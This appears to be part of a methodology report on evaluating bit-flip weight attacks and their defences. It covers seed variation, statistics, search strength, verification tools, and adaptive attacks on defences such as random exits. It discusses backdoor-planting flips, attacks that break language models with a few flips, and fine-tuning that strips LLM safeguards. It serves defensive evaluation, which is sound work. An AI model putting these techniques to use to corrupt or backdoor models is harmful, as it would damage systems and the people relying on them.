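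If even that is impractical, researchers can report the result for one network and explain why it might not transfer to others. They could write, "The defence tripled the number of flips that the gradient search needed on an 8-bit ResNet-20 trained on CIFAR-10. It protects the first three layers and leaves the biases unprotected, so we make no claim about transformers or about flips outside the 8-bit weights."

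## Repeating the experiment across training runs and attack samples

Two networks with the same architecture, number format and training data still end up with different weights if their training started from different random numbers. One can take far more bit flips to ruin than the other. The attack usually involves chance as well, so an evaluation needs to repeat both the training and the attack.

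### Where the variation comes from

The training seed is the number that starts the random number generator used in training. It determines the initial weights and usually the order of the training images. Training with a new seed gives a network with about the same accuracy, but the most damaging bits may be in different places. Training settings, such as the learning rate (how far each training step moves the weights), are chosen rather than random, but they still add uncertainty for a reader when a paper leaves some of them out.

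The 2019 search ranks bits using a small random sample of images, the attack set, and a different sample can give a different list of flips. Other attacks depend less on the sample. *SilentStriker* used three generated sets of questions, each in sizes from 1 to 20, and found that the variety of questions had little effect and that two questions were enough. The sign-flip attack in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* picks the same weights every time. A variant uses one random input, and its accuracy loss had a standard deviation of only 0.02 over ten such inputs. Repeating either version on one network gives almost no information about other trained copies. On real hardware, results also vary with the memory module, because each module has its own flip profile.

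An attacker with full knowledge of a model can run the search offline on 20 attack sets and use the shortest list of flips, so the average over attack sets understates the threat from that attacker. Nobody outside the victim's organisation can choose the training seed, so the average over copies describes what an attacker can expect from a typical victim. The owner of one deployed model needs to test only that model.

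### Five copies, five attacks each

Hector and colleagues trained each architecture five times with different seeds. They attacked every copy five times, each time with a different random sample of 256 training images, for 25 attacks per architecture. The table gives the mean number of flips for each copy, with the standard deviation over its five attacks in brackets.

| Copy | VGG-11 to 11% accuracy | VGG-11 to 25% | ResNet-20 to 11% | ResNet-20 to 25% |
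|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 (36.0) | 14.2 (4.2) | 20.6 (5.1) | 8.8 (1.8) |
| 2 | 55.4 (20.9) | 13.8 (2.7) | 18.8 (8.3) | 8.0 (0.6) |
| 3 | 81.6 (25.5) | 16.0 (2.2) | 21.4 (4.5) | 9.6 (1.0) |
| 4 | 42.6 (9.0) | 13.2 (1.5) | 27.4 (11.2) | 12.4 (1.0) |
| 5 | 113.2 (51.9) | 19.6 (3.8) | 7.0 (2.1) | 3.6 (0.5) |
| Mean of the copies | 73.0 | 15.4 | 19.0 | 8.5 |
| Standard deviation between copies | 27.0 | 2.6 | 7.5 | 3.2 |

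Researchers who trained only one VGG-11 could have reported 43 flips or 113, depending on the copy, and either figure would have been accurate for that copy. Repeating the attack on the same copy would not have revealed this variation. The five attacks on copy 4 gave fairly similar results, and the usual 95% interval for their mean, 30 to 55, excludes the five-copy mean of 73. Accuracy before the attack would not have revealed it either, since VGG-11 copies trained with these settings all scored between 87.5% and 88.3%.

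Suppose a team tests a defence that does nothing by comparing one undefended copy with one "defended" copy. The five VGG-11 copies can fill these two roles in 20 ways. In five of these pairings, the defence appears to multiply the number of flips the attack needs by at least 1.5, and at most by 2.7. If the attack's goal is 25% accuracy instead, none of the pairings shows an increase of half or more.

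The milder goal doesn't always reduce the variation between copies by much. For VGG-11, it cuts the standard deviation from 37% of the mean to 17%, but for ResNet-20 only from 39% to 38%, because copy 5 is much weaker than the others at both goals. Variation of this size also makes architectures harder to compare. At the 75% goal, VGG-11's advantage over ResNet-20 is 0.6 flips with a standard error of 0.4, so it could easily be chance.

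### Two results for one VGG-11

*Defending and Harnessing the Bit-Flip Based Adversarial Weight Attack* (He, Rakin and colleagues, 2020) reports two experiments attacking an undefended VGG-11. The attack took an average of 56.6 bit flips in one (standard deviation 35.2) and 16.4 in the other (standard deviation 1.14). Hector and colleagues, who describe both as experiments on the same model, reran the original code and got an average close to 56.

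The problem also appears in the public code repository. To help others reproduce the result, He and colleagues released a trained VGG-11, which needed only 10 flips. Hector and colleagues found that all of its weights were close to zero except one in each layer, whose absolute value was close to 3.

One such weight makes every flip in its layer more damaging. The largest weight sets the layer's scale, so if that weight is 3, flipping the top bit of any weight in the layer moves it by about 3. If the next-largest weight were 0.3, removing the extreme one would reduce the scale tenfold, and the same flip would move a weight by only 0.3. None of the five VGG-11 copies that Hector and colleagues trained had this pattern.

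The released model lets others reproduce a low flip count, but it is unrepresentative of VGG-11 networks in general. It also doesn't fully explain the two published averages, because there is no evidence that either experiment used it. The thirtyfold difference in standard deviation would be surprising if only the attack sets differed, so the two experiments probably used different trained weights. Dividing each layer's largest absolute weight by, say, the 99.9th percentile of that layer's absolute weights would have quickly exposed the odd model. A very large ratio means that a few weights set the scale for the whole layer.

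The choice of baseline also affects claims about defences. The abstract of the 2020 paper reports that its defence makes the attack need 480.1 times as many flips on VGG-11 and 19.3 times as many on ResNet-20. If the first ratio uses the baseline of 16.4 flips, replacing it with 56.6 would reduce the ratio to 139, which is still large. But a rival defence with a true ratio of 200 would look better or worse than this one depending on which undefended VGG-11 the researchers used.

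### Training settings

Networks called "VGG-11" can be trained in different ways, and Hector and colleagues used two training procedures in the same study. The first, copied from the 2020 paper, runs for 160 epochs with batch normalization (which rescales the values passing through a layer) and light dropout (which randomly switches off neurons during training). The second, used for the table above, runs for 40 epochs with heavier dropout and no batch normalization. Networks trained with the first procedure reached about 92% accuracy, and those trained with the second reached about 88%.

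They then compared initial learning rates of 0.1 and 0.01 on three networks:

- On ResNet-20, the rate made no visible difference to the attack.
- On VGG-11, the lower rate made the network more robust for goals below 40% accuracy, by almost 20 flips at a goal of 20%.
- On the fully connected digit classifier, the two rates differed by about 45 flips at the random-guess goal.

The VGG-11 difference is large compared with the variation between copies at the 25% goal, so different seeds probably don't explain it. But the learning rate may not be the only cause, because the VGG-11 networks with the lower rate also trained for 25 epochs instead of 40 and were about 2.5 points less accurate. The comparison on the fully connected network isolates the learning rate better, because both versions trained for 40 epochs.

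Initialisation had less effect. Hector and colleagues drew the starting weights from normal or uniform distributions, with and without Xavier scaling, which keeps the variance of the signals similar from layer to layer. They saw no significant difference on VGG-11 or ResNet-20. On the fully connected network, the largest shift was about 10 flips, in favour of a uniform distribution.

When a defence requires retraining, its effect is hard to separate from the effects of training settings. If the defended network trained at a learning rate of 0.01 and the undefended one at 0.1, a gain of 45 flips on a fully connected network could come entirely from the learning rate. The undefended copies need the same settings as the defended ones, except where the defence requires a change.

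### How many copies and how many attacks

Attacks on the same copy share that copy's peculiarities, so they are not independent results about the architecture. Statisticians call this a nested design, because the attacks sit within copies. Write σ_c for the standard deviation between copies and σ_a for the standard deviation between attacks on one copy. With k copies and a attacks on each, the standard error of the overall mean is

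SE = √(σ_c²/k + σ_a²/(k × a))

More attacks reduce only the second term. If k is 1, the first term stays at σ_c² however many attacks the team runs.

Both standard deviations can be estimated from the table of five copies. For VGG-11 at the 11% goal, σ_a is about 36 flips, after correcting the printed deviations for dividing by five instead of four. The variance of the five copy means is 731, but part of that comes from averaging only five attacks per copy. Subtracting this part gives σ_c² = 731 − 36²/5, so σ_c is about 22. For ResNet-20 at the 25% goal, σ_a is 1.2 and σ_c is 3.1, so the copies vary more than the attacks do.

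The next table shows the standard error, in flips, that these values imply for four designs.

| Design | VGG-11 to 11% (mean 73) | ResNet-20 to 25% (mean 8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 copy, 25 attacks | 22.9 | 3.2 |
| 5 copies, 5 attacks each | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| 5 copies, 25 attacks each | 10.2 | 1.4 |
| 25 copies, 1 attack each | 8.4 | 0.7 |

With 25 attacks on one VGG-11, a team that treated them as independent would calculate a standard error of 36/√25, or about 7 flips. The real uncertainty about VGG-11 in general is about 23. The number of independent results that n attacks on one copy are worth is

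n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ), with ρ = σ_c² / (σ_c² + σ_a²)

For VGG-11 at the 11% goal, ρ is 0.27, and 25 attacks give about as much information about the architecture as 3.4 independent results. For ResNet-20 at the 25% goal, ρ is 0.87, and 25 attacks give as much as 1.1 independent results, so the 24 attacks after the first add almost nothing.

A simple way to get a valid interval is to average the flip counts from the attacks on each copy and treat the copy means as the data. The five VGG-11 means give 73 ± 34 flips, or 39 to 107. Treating all 25 attacks as independent would give 56 to 90, an interval half as wide.

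Five copies still give only a rough estimate of σ_c. If all the VGG-11 copies were equally robust, their means at the 11% goal would still differ this much about one time in twenty, so the range from 43 to 113 is weaker evidence of real differences than it appears. The ResNet-20 copies clearly differ at the 25% goal.

The best split between training and attacking depends on cost. If training a copy costs T and an attack costs A, the most efficient number of attacks per copy is about

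a = (σ_a / σ_c) × √(T/A)

When training a copy takes ten times as much compute as an attack, this gives five attacks per copy for VGG-11 at the 11% goal and one for ResNet-20 at the 25% goal. A small pilot, such as three copies with three attacks each, gives a first estimate of the ratio.

The number of copies a study needs then depends on the size of the effect it has to detect. The table gives the smallest observed ratio of defended to undefended flips for which a 95% interval would exclude no effect. The calculation uses logarithms of the VGG-11 copy means and assumes that defended copies vary as much as undefended ones.

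| Copies of each kind | Goal of 11% accuracy | Goal of 25% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2.3 times | 1.4 times |
| 5 | 1.7 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |

Three copies would be enough to detect a 19-fold improvement. Showing that a defence raises the flip count by half takes about ten copies if the attack aims to reduce the network to random guessing, or three if it aims for 25% accuracy. If the defence works on a network that is already trained, the team can attack each copy with and without the defence. This usually takes fewer copies, because much of the variation between them cancels out.

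Few teams can afford to train even two copies of a language model with billions of parameters. They can still attack one public model many times, which gives sound evidence about that model. Testing more public models broadens the evidence, but with only one copy of each, teams can't tell whether a difference between two models comes from their architecture or from the particular training run.

### Runs that fail

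When an evaluation limits the number of flips, some attacks stop at the limit without reaching their goal. These runs have no count of flips needed to succeed, so a median over successful runs leaves them out. Suppose attack A succeeds in 10% of runs and needs a median of 5 flips in those runs, while attack B always succeeds and needs a median of 12. Ranking the attacks by these medians would put A first, even though it fails in 90% of runs.

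Abumandour and colleagues report medians of this kind for CoarseHammer, 14 flips for the hardest image network and 24 for the hardest language model, but they also give the success rates. Their most useful figure has a curve for each model showing the share of 1,000 runs that have reached random guessing after each number of flips. A reader can use it to look up how often 10 flips are enough, for example. The median over all runs is the point where the curve crosses 50%. For the model with the lowest overall success rate, 81.5%, that point is the 61st percentile of the successful runs (50/81.5), so it is at least as high as their median. If fewer than half the runs succeed, the median over all runs lies beyond the limit, and a paper should report that instead of a number.

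With 1,000 runs, a success rate of 81.5% has a 95% interval of about ±2.4 points. That interval applies only to the one trained copy used in each test, because the runs differ only in which bits flip. A different copy might have a different success rate. Small experiments give less precise estimates. If five out of five runs succeed, the true success rate could still be as low as 55%, and if 25 out of 25 succeed, it could be as low as 89%.

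An evaluation needs many runs to catch rare outcomes, especially when the rare outcome is the harmful one. *Rotated Robustness* (2026) flipped random bits in the 8-bit weights of OPT-125M, a small language model, at a rate of 3 in 10,000. Perplexity stayed close to normal in most of the 500 trials, but it rose above 100 in 26 of them (5.2%) and reached 6,442 in the worst.

An evaluator who ran five such trials would have had a 77% chance of seeing no severe failure, and would have needed 57 trials for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. The median over all 500 trials would look healthy, while the mean would depend heavily on a few extreme trials, since the worst one alone adds 13 points. The share of trials above a stated threshold describes these results better than the median or the mean.

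### The same problem in tests of fine-tuning safeguards

Tests of language model safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning (further training by a user) have the same problem. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2024) retested two such safeguards, RepNoise and TAR, on the models their developers had released. The original RepNoise test never shuffled the training data, so it gave the same result every time. With shuffling and five random seeds, the worst run at two learning rates made the protected model almost as harmful as the unprotected one. TAR is meant to keep a model from answering questions about hazardous biology better than chance (25%). Its developers had reported that two attacks failed completely and a third recovered only about 45% accuracy, but the best of five repeats exceeded 60% for each of the three. The published results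 were within the range of the reruns, so they were accurate reports of single runs. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues, 2025) found that changing only the seed could move a small model's harmfulness score from 0.73 to 0.82 after harmless fine-tuning. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) instead searches 40 settings for each pair of attack and model and reports the most harmful result that keeps most of the model's ability. This suits a question about the worst case, but the highest of 40 noisy scores tends to be partly luck, and rerunning that setting with new seeds would show how much.

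## Checking that the attack is strong enough

Repeating an attack shows how much its result varies, but a poor search can overestimate the number of bit flips needed on every repeat. Let N* be the smallest number of flips that reaches a given goal on a given network. A search that reaches the goal with N flips proves only that N* ≤ N, because a better search might reach it with fewer.

A paper that presents an attack needs only an upper bound on the number of flips required, because a better search could only show that the threat is worse. A claim that a model resists attack needs a lower bound, which a search normally can't provide. The exception is a search that succeeds with a single flip, since no attack can need fewer.

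Papers on defences often report the ratio of two upper bounds on the number of flips needed to ruin a network, one with the defence and one without. Suppose 5 well-chosen flips would ruin the network either way, but the search finds 10 flips for the plain network and 50 for the defended one. The paper would report a fivefold improvement, although the defence has only made the search less effective. Tailoring the attack to the defence is one remedy, but a search can also fail badly on an undefended network.

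### An attack that improved when confined to one layer

Hector and colleagues added a convolutional layer, with 32 filters of 3 by 3 weights, to the front of their fully connected digit classifier and called the result C-CNN. The standard 2019 search made almost all its bit flips in the last layer. When they confined the same search to the first layer, it lowered accuracy to 20% with over 50 fewer flips, although that layer has only 288 filter weights.

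An attacker who may flip any bit can also make any flips allowed to an attacker restricted to one layer. The best unrestricted attack therefore never needs more flips than the best restricted one. If a restricted search finds an attack that needs fewer flips than the unrestricted search's best, the unrestricted search has missed a better attack. An evaluator can conclude this without knowing the minimum number of flips.

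The search missed the better attack because of how it uses gradients. The error signal ρⱼ in a weight's gradient depends on the weights of the next layer:

ρⱼ = (Σₖ wⱼₖ × ρₖ) × φ′(oⱼ)

Here wⱼₖ are the weights from neuron j to the next layer, and φ′(oⱼ) is the slope of the activation function at the neuron's sum oⱼ. A flip that enlarges a weight near the output can therefore enlarge the gradients in all earlier layers. Hector and colleagues measured C-CNN's gradients before the attack and after ten flips, all in the last layer. The gradients in the convolutional layer had risen significantly, so the initial ranking had understated how useful that layer was.

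The search also evaluates one flip at a time. Suppose a flip in the last layer always adds 2 to the loss. A flip in the first layer adds only 1 alone, but three of them together add 12, because the later layers enlarge the combined error. The search compares 2 with 1 in every round, so it always picks the last layer and never finds the better combination.

On the fully connected network without the extra layer, an attack confined to the first layer needed about 40 more flips than the standard search to reduce accuracy to 50%. Each of the 401,408 weights in that layer links one pixel to one neuron, whereas a filter weight acts at hundreds of positions in the image, so flips in this layer probably do less damage in combination. The standard search starts near the output, where this network's gradients are largest, and its flips can create new targets by raising the gradients of earlier layers.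 Flips in the first layer have little of this effect because they leave the later weights unchanged.

Language models show the same contradiction. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* includes 1P-DNL, a variant of its weight-size attack that also uses gradients from one random input. The table gives the number of sign flips 1P-DNL needed to remove at least 90% of a model's accuracy on 50 mathematics problems.

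| Model | First five blocks only | All layers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 4 | Not reached with 100 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-Nano-8B | 17 | Not reached with 100 |

A researcher who searched all layers would have reported that two of the models withstand 100 flips, when 4 and 17 flips were enough. The attack ranks the weights once and takes the highest-ranked, which for these models were probably mostly harmless weights in later layers. For Qwen3-4B, searching all layers worked better than restricting the search. An evaluator can't know in advance which search will be better and so has to run both.

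### Random flips as a baseline

Flipping bits at random is easy and needs no knowledge of the model, so it is a useful baseline but a poor substitute for a real attack. Abumandour and colleagues found that up to 64 uniformly random flips hardly changed the median accuracy of most of the models that CoarseHammer ruined.

In *Random and Adversarial Bit Error Robustness*, Stutz, Chandramoorthy and colleagues (2021) measured both kinds of error on 8-bit image classifiers. When they flipped a random 1% of the bits in a network with 5.5 million weights (about 440,000 flips), its average test error was 32%. Without their protective training, up to 320 chosen flips, less than a thousandth as many, raised the error above 90%.

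An attacker needs to find only one bit whose flip ruins the model, and random tests can't rule out such bits because a model has too many to sample. Suppose an evaluator makes 1,000 runs of 64 random flips on a language model with 3.2 billion 8-bit weights and sees no damage. With 95% confidence, the share of bits that would each ruin the model if flipped is below about 3/64,000. The model has almost 26 billion weight bits, so as many as 1.2 million of these bits could remain.

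The damage from random flips also depends on the type of bit. In many of the 48 ImageNet classifiers that DNL attacked, even 100,000 random sign flips did not consistently reduce accuracy. In Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, a single random flip of a top exponent bit reduced accuracy to 6%. *Invisible Hands* assumes that random corruption does not disrupt language models, but this assumption is too broad unless it specifies the number format and which bits are corrupted.

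A random baseline is most informative when it matches the attack in everything except the choice of weights. Two sign flips chosen by weight size in the first five blocks of the Qwen model reduced its accuracy to 0%, while 27 random sign flips in the same blocks left it at 70%, so the choice of weights did the damage. CoarseHammer, by contrast, flips random bits inside a few well-chosen tensors. Its success comes entirely from the choice of region, so a baseline of random flips in the same region would do just as well.

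### Ways to choose the bits

Most searches rank bits by some estimate of how much a flip would raise the loss. If a flip changes a weight by Δw, then

ΔL ≈ g × Δw + ½ × H × (Δw)²

where g is the gradient and H the curvature of the loss. Different methods keep different parts of this formula.

The 2019 search uses the gradient term. The top bits in one layer of an 8-bit model all move their weights by the same amount, so ranking them by gradient is the same as ranking them by g × Δw. A sign flip in a floating-point weight gives Δw = −2w, so there the gradient term is proportional to gradient times weight. Hector and colleagues cite evidence that this product works better than the gradient alone on sparse networks, in which most weights are zero. DNL's ranking by weight size leaves out the gradient and any differences in curvature. 1P-DNL adds both back with the score

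|w| + |g × w + ½ × g² × w²|

in which g² stands in for the curvature and g comes from the model's summed outputs on one random input.

The next table compares four searches on ImageNet classifiers by the number of flips and the share of the original accuracy those flips removed. ZeBRA, from 2021, replaces the attacker's data with synthetic images. *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* describes the networks as 8-bit models, although, as noted earlier, it also reports matching figures for full-precision models.

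| Network | 2019 search | ZeBRA | DNL | 1P-DNL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 17 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.8% | 3 flips, 99.9% | 2 flips, 99.8% |
| ResNet-50 | 5 flips, 99.7% | 5 flips, 99.7% | 8 flips, 99.7% | 1 flip, 99.4% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 3 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.7% | 2 flips, 99.8% | 2 flips, 99.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 10 flips, 90.9% | 10 flips, 45.8% | 5 flips, 99.3% | 4 flips, 99.1% |

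On ResNet-50, the first bit flip chosen by the 2019 search removed only 5.5% of the accuracy, while 1P-DNL found a flip that removed 99.4%. If both ran on the same stored weights, the 2019 search missed a flip that does 18 times as much damage. It probably never tested that flip, because it tries only the bit with the largest gradient in each layer.

Ranking weights one by one also ignores how flips interact. If a filter has weights 2 and −2 on two neighbouring pixels that both equal 0.5, its normal response is 0. Flipping the first weight's sign changes the response to −2, but flipping the second as well brings it back to 0. DNL therefore allows only one flip per filter.

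An evolutionary search, like the one in *AttentionBreaker*, scores whole sets of bit flips. It keeps many candidate sets, discards the least damaging, and combines and randomly alters the rest. This can find combinations that a greedy search misses, but it takes many runs of the model. The search found three flips that broke an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, but three is only an upper bound on the number needed. *SBFA* later broke a closely related model with one flip, though its attacker could also change the high-precision numbers. *SBFA* also found critical bits in many layers and parameter types, so a search confined to one type may miss many of them.

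Stutz and colleagues use projected gradient ascent, which fixes a budget of bit flips and optimizes them together. The attack starts from a random set of flips and moves every weight in the direction that raises the loss. It then keeps only the largest changes that fit the budget, with at most one flipped bit per weight, and repeats both steps. Later steps can drop an early flip that proves unhelpful, whereas the 2019 search seldom reverses one. Stutz and colleagues report that their attack is more effective and more efficient than the 2019 search.

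| Method | What it can miss |
|---|---|
| Gradient | Combinations of flips, and large changes that the gradient predicts badly |
| Gradient times weight | Weights near zero, which a top-bit flip in an 8-bit model can still make large |
| Weight size | Small weights with a large effect, and flips that cancel each other |
| One layer first, then weights within it (*Invisible Hands*) | Combinations spread over several layers |
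| Evolutionary search | Bits outside its starting pool, and sets it has not reached when it stops |
| Projected gradient ascent | Several flips in one weight, and better solutions far from its starting points |

An attack's strength also depends on the attacker's data. Ghavami, Sadati and colleagues (2021), in *BDFA*, ran the 2019 search on synthetic images adjusted to match the averages and variances stored in the network's normalization layers. After 30 flips, a VGG16 on CIFAR-10 still had 24.3% accuracy, compared with 11.5% when the search used real images. The attack was also weaker with synthetic images in two of the other three comparisons, and about equally strong in the third, on a ResNet50 with 100 classes. An evaluator modelling an attacker without real data should also run the attack with real data, if it is available, and report both results. The difference shows how much protection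 comes only from keeping the data private.

### Proving a lower bound

To prove that no attack within a budget can succeed, an evaluator has to rule out every set of bit flips within that budget. Testing the sets one by one is feasible only for single flips. An 8-bit ResNet-20 has about 2.2 million weight bits. If each test takes a tenth of a second, testing all single flips takes two and a half days, while testing all pairs would take more than 7,000 years.

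Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Verification of Bit-Flip Attacks against Quantized Neural Networks*, developed a faster method called BFAVerifier. It takes a network, an image and a limit on the attacker, and checks whether any permitted change to one parameter could alter the predicted class. It can also cover a range of small changes to the image at the same time. The check has two stages:

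1. For each parameter, replace its value with an interval that contains every value the flips could produce, and calculate how far the outputs could move. If the correct class always stays ahead, the parameter is safe. The calculated range is wider than the true one, so a failure at this stage proves nothing.
2. Pass the remaining parameters to an exact optimisation program, which either proves that they are safe or returns a harmful change.

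Zhang and colleagues prove that the general problem is NP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Their largest test of the first stage on 8-bit networks took 15 hours of GPU time, compared with 488 hours for checking each possible change separately.

They checked six small 8-bit digit classifiers, with about 8,000 to 52,000 parameters, on 20 unaltered images each. In 51 of the 120 cases they proved that no single flip could change the answer, and in the other 69 they found one that did. All 20 cases were proved safe for a network with five hidden layers of 30 neurons, but none were for a network with five layers of 50. They also tested 45 small networks for aircraft collision avoidance on safety properties that held before any flip. Changes to a single parameter broke the property in 133 of 165 checks, and the tool proved safety in 14 and ran out of time in 18.

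The largest networks in which BFAVerifier checked every parameter have about 110,000 and 130,000 parameters, and even ResNet-20 is about twice as large as the bigger one. Across 720 checks on these two networks, BFAVerifier proved safety in 612, found a harmful change in 20 and reached its one-hour limit in 88. For networks of up to six million parameters, it ran only its first stage, on samples of at most 100 weights and 100 biases per layer. This bounds the effect of bit flips in the sampled parameters but gives no guarantee for the whole network.

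The bounds are also low. Some checks allow up to four flips, but all in the same parameter. They don't cover flips in two different parameters, so a successful proof shows only that an attacker who can flip bits anywhere needs at least two flips. A network with 52,460 parameters of 8 bits each has 419,680 possible single flips, but 88 billion ways to flip one bit in each of two parameters. Zhang and colleagues leave attacks on several parameters to future work.

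The proofs apply to networks that store their biases in the same 4 or 8 bits as their weights, and they assume the attacker can't change the scales. Many deployed 8-bit models have 32-bit biases, which CoarseHammer targets, and a proof about 8-bit biases would not cover these. The method is still useful for strengthening attacks on small networks, because a search can focus on the few parameters that the method can't prove safe.

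### What a referee can ask for

Larger models currently have no useful lower bound, so evaluators have to make the upper bound as tight as possible. A referee can ask for four checks.

A paper should try several search methods that rank bits by different quantities, as the 2019 search and DNL do. It should report the best attack result on each network, since an attacker would use the best method and an average over methods would hide that result.

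The evaluator repeats the attack with the search restricted to one layer or group of layers at a time, and separately to weights, biases and scales. If any restricted search succeeds with fewer changes than the full search, the evaluator should report the lower count and treat the full search as unreliable for that network.

More search effort can make an attack stronger. Stutz and colleagues report the worst result over 80 restarts of their attacks. If a weakness shows up in a share p of restarts, the chance of finding it in R restarts is 1 − (1 − p)^R. Eighty restarts give a 95% chance of finding a weakness that appears in 3.7% of them, while with five restarts it would have to appear in 45%. For the greedy search, more effort can mean testing the ten best bits in each layer instead of one. Once the search finishes, it takes little compute to undo each flip in turn and leave it undone if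 the model still meets the attacker's goal. If doubling the effort still lowers the number of flips, the search hasn't converged.

**Accuracy should fall to random guessing as the budget grows.** An attacker can leave extra flips unused, so a larger budget can't raise the lowest accuracy the attacker can reach. A search can still do worse with more flips. When DNL attacked only the first layer of ShuffleNetV2, one flip removed 59.5% of the accuracy and two removed 53.7%. The curve should therefore show, at each budget, the lowest accuracy found with that many flips or fewer. It should also extend far enough to reach random guessing, because an attacker with no limit could overwrite the whole model. A curve that flattens well above that level, like those of the all-layer attacks that failed with 100 flips, is a reason to suspect a weak search before concluding that the model is robust.

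## Testing a defence against an attacker who knows it

Weight reconstruction is a defence that spreads the effect of a changed weight over many other weights. Tol and colleagues tested it with their backdoor attack, which had a success rate of 91.5% on an undefended ResNet-32 after 95 bit flips. They first planned the flips without accounting for the defence, and the success rate on the defended network was only 32.9%. When they planned the flips on the defended network itself, the success rate rose to 94.0%, and the model still classified 89.5% of normal images correctly. If they had stopped after the first test, they would have reported that the defence cut the attack's success rate by almost two thirds.

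The second test used an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces. A thorough search of the undefended network can't replace it, because however long the search runs, it finds bits that matter in that network, and those bits may not matter in the defended one.

### A procedure in four steps

1. Write down what the defence has to keep secret, such as a key or the outcome of a random draw. The attacker gets everything else, including the code, the thresholds and the protected weights.
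2. Look for the weakest part. This may be a number that the defence doesn't cover, a component that every answer passes through, or the data that the defence itself stores.
3. Design an attack on that part and run it alongside the existing attacks.
4. Measure how much more the attacker has to pay.

If the price is a number of flips, the extra cost is the ratio

R = N_D / N₀

where N_D is the smallest number of flips that any attack needed on the defended model and N₀ the smallest on the undefended one. N_D has to include attacks that ignore the defence, because an informed attacker can still use them. Both numbers are upper bounds, so a weak search on either side distorts the ratio.

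Tol and colleagues show that an attacker who knows about weight reconstruction can get round it. They don't report how many bit flips their attack used, so their test doesn't show how much effort that takes.

### Random exits and the attacks of 2023

*Aegis* is a useful example because it tested its defence against adaptive attacks from the start, and other researchers attacked the defence again three years later. The defence leaves the original network unchanged and attaches a small classifier, called an exit, to each of many hidden layers. For each image, it picks a few exits at random (three on the CIFAR-10 networks). The image passes through the network to the first of these exits, and if that exit's confidence is above 95%, the defence returns its prediction. Otherwise the image continues to the next chosen exit. If the image reaches the last one, the defence returns that exit's prediction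 whatever its confidence.

When a network chooses at random which exit gives each answer, an attacker who has damaged only the final layer leaves most answers unaffected. Fixed exits would have the same effect, but the attacker could learn which ones matter. In one network with fixed exits, over 75% of the images were classified at just three of them. Random selection spreads the answers almost evenly across the exits.

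The team also prepared the exits for damaged inputs. They flipped important bits in a copy of the network, recorded the resulting outputs of its hidden layers, and trained the exits on both these and normal outputs. This lowered the success rate of one adaptive attack by 4 to 18 percentage points.

The attacker in these tests knows everything except the random draws. To adapt an existing backdoor attack, the team added two terms for every exit to the loss that the attack minimises:

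L* = L + Σᵢ [ℓ(Cᵢ(x), y) + ℓ(Cᵢ(x + Δ), t)]

Here L is the original loss, Cᵢ is exit i, x is a normal image with the label y, Δ is the trigger and t is the attacker's class. The first term keeps exit i accurate on normal images, and the second makes it output t when the trigger is present. The new attack has to work on every exit, so it no longer matters which one the software picks.

The next table gives the average success rates over eight combinations of network and dataset, with 50 flips. TBT and ProFlip plant backdoors, and TA-LBF makes the network misclassify one chosen image.

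| Attack | No defence | Fixed exits, original attack | Fixed exits, adapted attack | *Aegis*, original attack | *Aegis*, adapted attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TBT | 80% | 38% | 72% | 17% | 41% |
| TA-LBF | 81% | 26% | 93% | 10% | 31% |
| ProFlip | 88% | 53% | 75% | 22% | 37% |

Fixed exits look like a strong defence against the original TA-LBF, but they are worse than no defence against the adapted version. Random exits protect much better against adapted attacks, although adapting the attacks still raised their success rates by a factor of 1.7 to 3.3.

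A success rate of 41% may also understate the danger, because the software draws new exits for every query, so an attacker who can submit the same image repeatedly gets several chances. If the attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 79% of the time. They are probably not fully independent, since the attack may fail on some images at every exit. An evaluation could measure this by repeating queries.

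The adapted attacks were sometimes weaker than they could have been. On Tiny-ImageNet, a dataset of small photographs in 200 classes, the adapted TA-LBF did slightly worse than the original on both networks (16.2% against 20.1%, and 15.0% against 17.3%), so an informed attacker would have used the original. The budget of 50 flips may be part of the reason, since VGG16 has about 15 exits, which leaves only about three flips for each.

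A version of ProFlip that may flip bits only in the first three hidden layers beat the adapted ProFlip in six of the eight settings, although the adapted version could choose bits anywhere. The team still considered this attack ineffective, partly because it lowered accuracy on normal images by 6 to 28 points and so would be easy to notice. That is a fair objection to a backdoor attack, but an attacker who only wants to ruin the model would see the lost accuracy as a success. The result was an early sign of the weakness that an attack in 2026 exposed.

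The team tested general damage, although the defence was not mainly meant to prevent it. They ran the 2019 search with its published code and recommended settings, and counted the bit flips it needed to reduce the model's accuracy to random guessing.

| Dataset | ResNet-32, without and with *Aegis* | VGG16, without and with *Aegis* |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20, 96 | 24, 74 |
| CIFAR-100 | 7, 269 | 39, 79 |
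| STL-10 | 13, 39 | 117, 3,068 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 17, 64 | 68, 143 |

Later papers quote the largest ratio, 38.4, but the median of the eight is 3.4. The team appears to have left the search unchanged, so these ratios measure how much harder the defence makes an existing attack.

The evaluation also included one attack on real memory, in which ten Rowhammer flips gave TBT a success rate of 77.8% on an unprotected network and 2.0% with the defence. This confirms that the flips are physically possible, but the attack was again the original one, which changes only the final layer.

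### The same defence in 2026

Abumandour and colleagues tested random exits against CoarseHammer, their attack on a network's high-precision numbers, using a ResNet18 with nine exits trained on CIFAR-10. The median number of bit flips needed to reduce the network to random guessing rose from 4 without the defence to 6 with it, and every run against the defended network still succeeded.

CoarseHammer was not redesigned for this defence and reused the flips from earlier runs. Most of its targets in this network happen to lie in the first convolution and the first group of residual blocks. At least eight of the nine exits receive the output of these layers, so those exits fail together.

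The position of the flip matters a lot, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the software spreads its answers evenly over nine exits, and a flip ruins eight of them. The remaining exit would still answer one image in nine, with perhaps 90% accuracy, while the others would be right about 10% of the time. Overall accuracy would be almost 19%, clearly above random guessing. A flip before the first exit ruins all nine, so choosing exits at random no longer helps.

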